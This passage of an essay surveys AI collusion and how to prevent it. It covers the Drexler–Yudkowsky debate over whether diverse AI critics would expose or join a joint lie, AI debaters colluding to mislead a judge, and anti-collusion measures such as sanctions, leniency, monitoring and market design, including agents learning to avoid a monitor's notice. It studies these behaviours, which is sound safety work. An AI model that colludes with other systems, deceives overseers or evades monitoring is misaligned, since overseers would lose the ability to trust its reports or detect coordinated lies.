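If each of 20 critics independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a joint lie, the lie survives with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the critics fall into two groups that each act as one, the probability rises to 81 per cent, and if all 20 are copies that act alike, it is 90 per cent. Drexler's argument therefore depends much more on how different the critics are than on how many there are. It also requires the designer to recognise a true accusation.

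Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, replies that 20 agents much more intelligent than the designer would see that they could all do better by cooperating. They could predict one another's reasoning and agree to cooperate with any agent likely to do the same. They wouldn't need similar goals, only goals that leave room for a mutual gain. People couldn't join because they can't predict the agents well enough. In his view, a designer who sets up conditions to prevent cooperation is betting that the agents won't find a way around them.

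Yudkowsky accepts that a designer might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but doubts that such systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answers that systems limited to bounded tasks could still do valuable work in engineering, planning and testing defences. He also objects that a general appeal to intelligence does not justify dismissing a promising approach, and that doing so would require something closer to a theorem.

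Other critics doubt that the diversity will exist. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* contrasts Drexler's picture of many specialised services with a field dominated by three large laboratories and their three main models, and notes that all instances of ChatGPT are copies of each other. The figures on shared errors support this worry to some extent, since models from different developers fail together more often than one would expect. But sharing a mistake is much easier than coordinating a lie, so those figures don't show whether the models would collude.

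A middle position accepts Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but not for two agents left to compete freely. An example is a debate in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, their total is always 1, so they have nothing to gain by colluding. Now suppose that each also values misleading the judge at 0.2. With no third agent to expose them, they can take turns arguing badly for the truth, and each then averages 0.7 per debate instead of 0.5.

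Drexler and Yudkowsky differ most on whether opposed rewards would prevent collusion. Such rewards remove the gain from colluding only if the agents care about nothing but those rewards. Yudkowsky argues that making two agents' goals exact opposites would require far more control over what AI systems want than current training methods give. A designer can test the scheme on today's models and look for joint lies. But neither side has evidence that would settle the question for systems much more capable than the designer, and I would not rely only on diversity among the systems to keep a scheme safe.

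### Human measures against collusion, applied to AI

Hammond and colleagues suggest learning from fields that already police groups of interacting agents, such as financial markets. Idowu and colleagues do this systematically, sorting human measures against collusion into sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance, then proposing AI versions of each and listing the obstacles. Their paper is a conceptual survey with no experiments of its own, so the support for each proposal comes from other people's work.

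Sanctions for an AI system could include a lower reward, the loss of tools or communication channels, or exclusion from the market. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing programs colluded much less when there was a higher penalty for charging above the market average. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) tests a penalty based on the expected damages from high prices. The penalty is largest when prices stay above the competitive level and shrinks as they return to it.

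A simulation can give its regulator the competitive price, which the designer of a new kind of market may not know. Idowu and colleagues also point out that it is hard to trace a collusive result to a particular agent or part of its training. A developer can escape a ban by changing a model slightly and releasing it under a new name, and excluding one copy achieves little if the others keep colluding.

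Leniency programmes offer immunity to the first cartel member to confess. For pricing software, Banerjee (2023) proposes guaranteeing the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Sellers then have no reason to fear retaliation, so they race to cut prices first, and in theory the designer never has to pay. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might file false reports or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent that learned to keep prices high by trial and error may also not recognise this as collusion, so it would have nothing to confess.

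Leniency depends on the agents having separate interests. Suppose that three agents each gain 10 from a joint lie, and that the first to confess gets 15 while the other two each pay a fine of 20. An agent that cares only about its own payoff gains 5 by confessing. But the confession lowers the group's total from 30 to −25, so agents rewarded for the total will keep quiet. Leniency is therefore most promising for models from different developers.

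AI systems are in some ways easier to monitor than people, because a platform can record every message, bid and tool call, and can replay an episode with the communication removed. The main difficulty is that models with similar training may share errors and so act alike without coordinating. The platform must then balance the risk of punishing innocent agents against the risk of missing real collusion. Idowu and colleagues add that agents may learn which patterns attract attention and avoid them.

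Suggested measures for market design are single sealed decisions, limited communication, delayed or aggregated information about rivals, changing pseudonyms, and a varied, changing population of agents. These measures make it harder for agents to form partnerships and check on each other. They do less against copies that can predict one another without contact, and they may also prevent useful cooperation. If pseudonyms also hide from the designer which agents are copies, the designer can't count those copies as one agent. The platform should therefore hide identities from the agents but keep its own record of them.

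Governance includes documenting how developers built and tuned each model, keeping the people who run the agents separate from those who oversee them, introducing new systems in stages, and giving people the power to shut them down. Idowu and colleagues doubt that human overseers can keep up with millions of interactions a day. They also note that responsibility for collusion may be unclear when one company trains a model, another tunes it and a third runs the market.

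Of these proposals, documentation best fits a reporting scheme. The designer can use a record of each agent's base model, later training and reward to identify which reports to count together, even before anyone has evidence of collusion. The record should also cover any AI overseers, since an overseer tuned from the same base model as the agents may share their blind spots.
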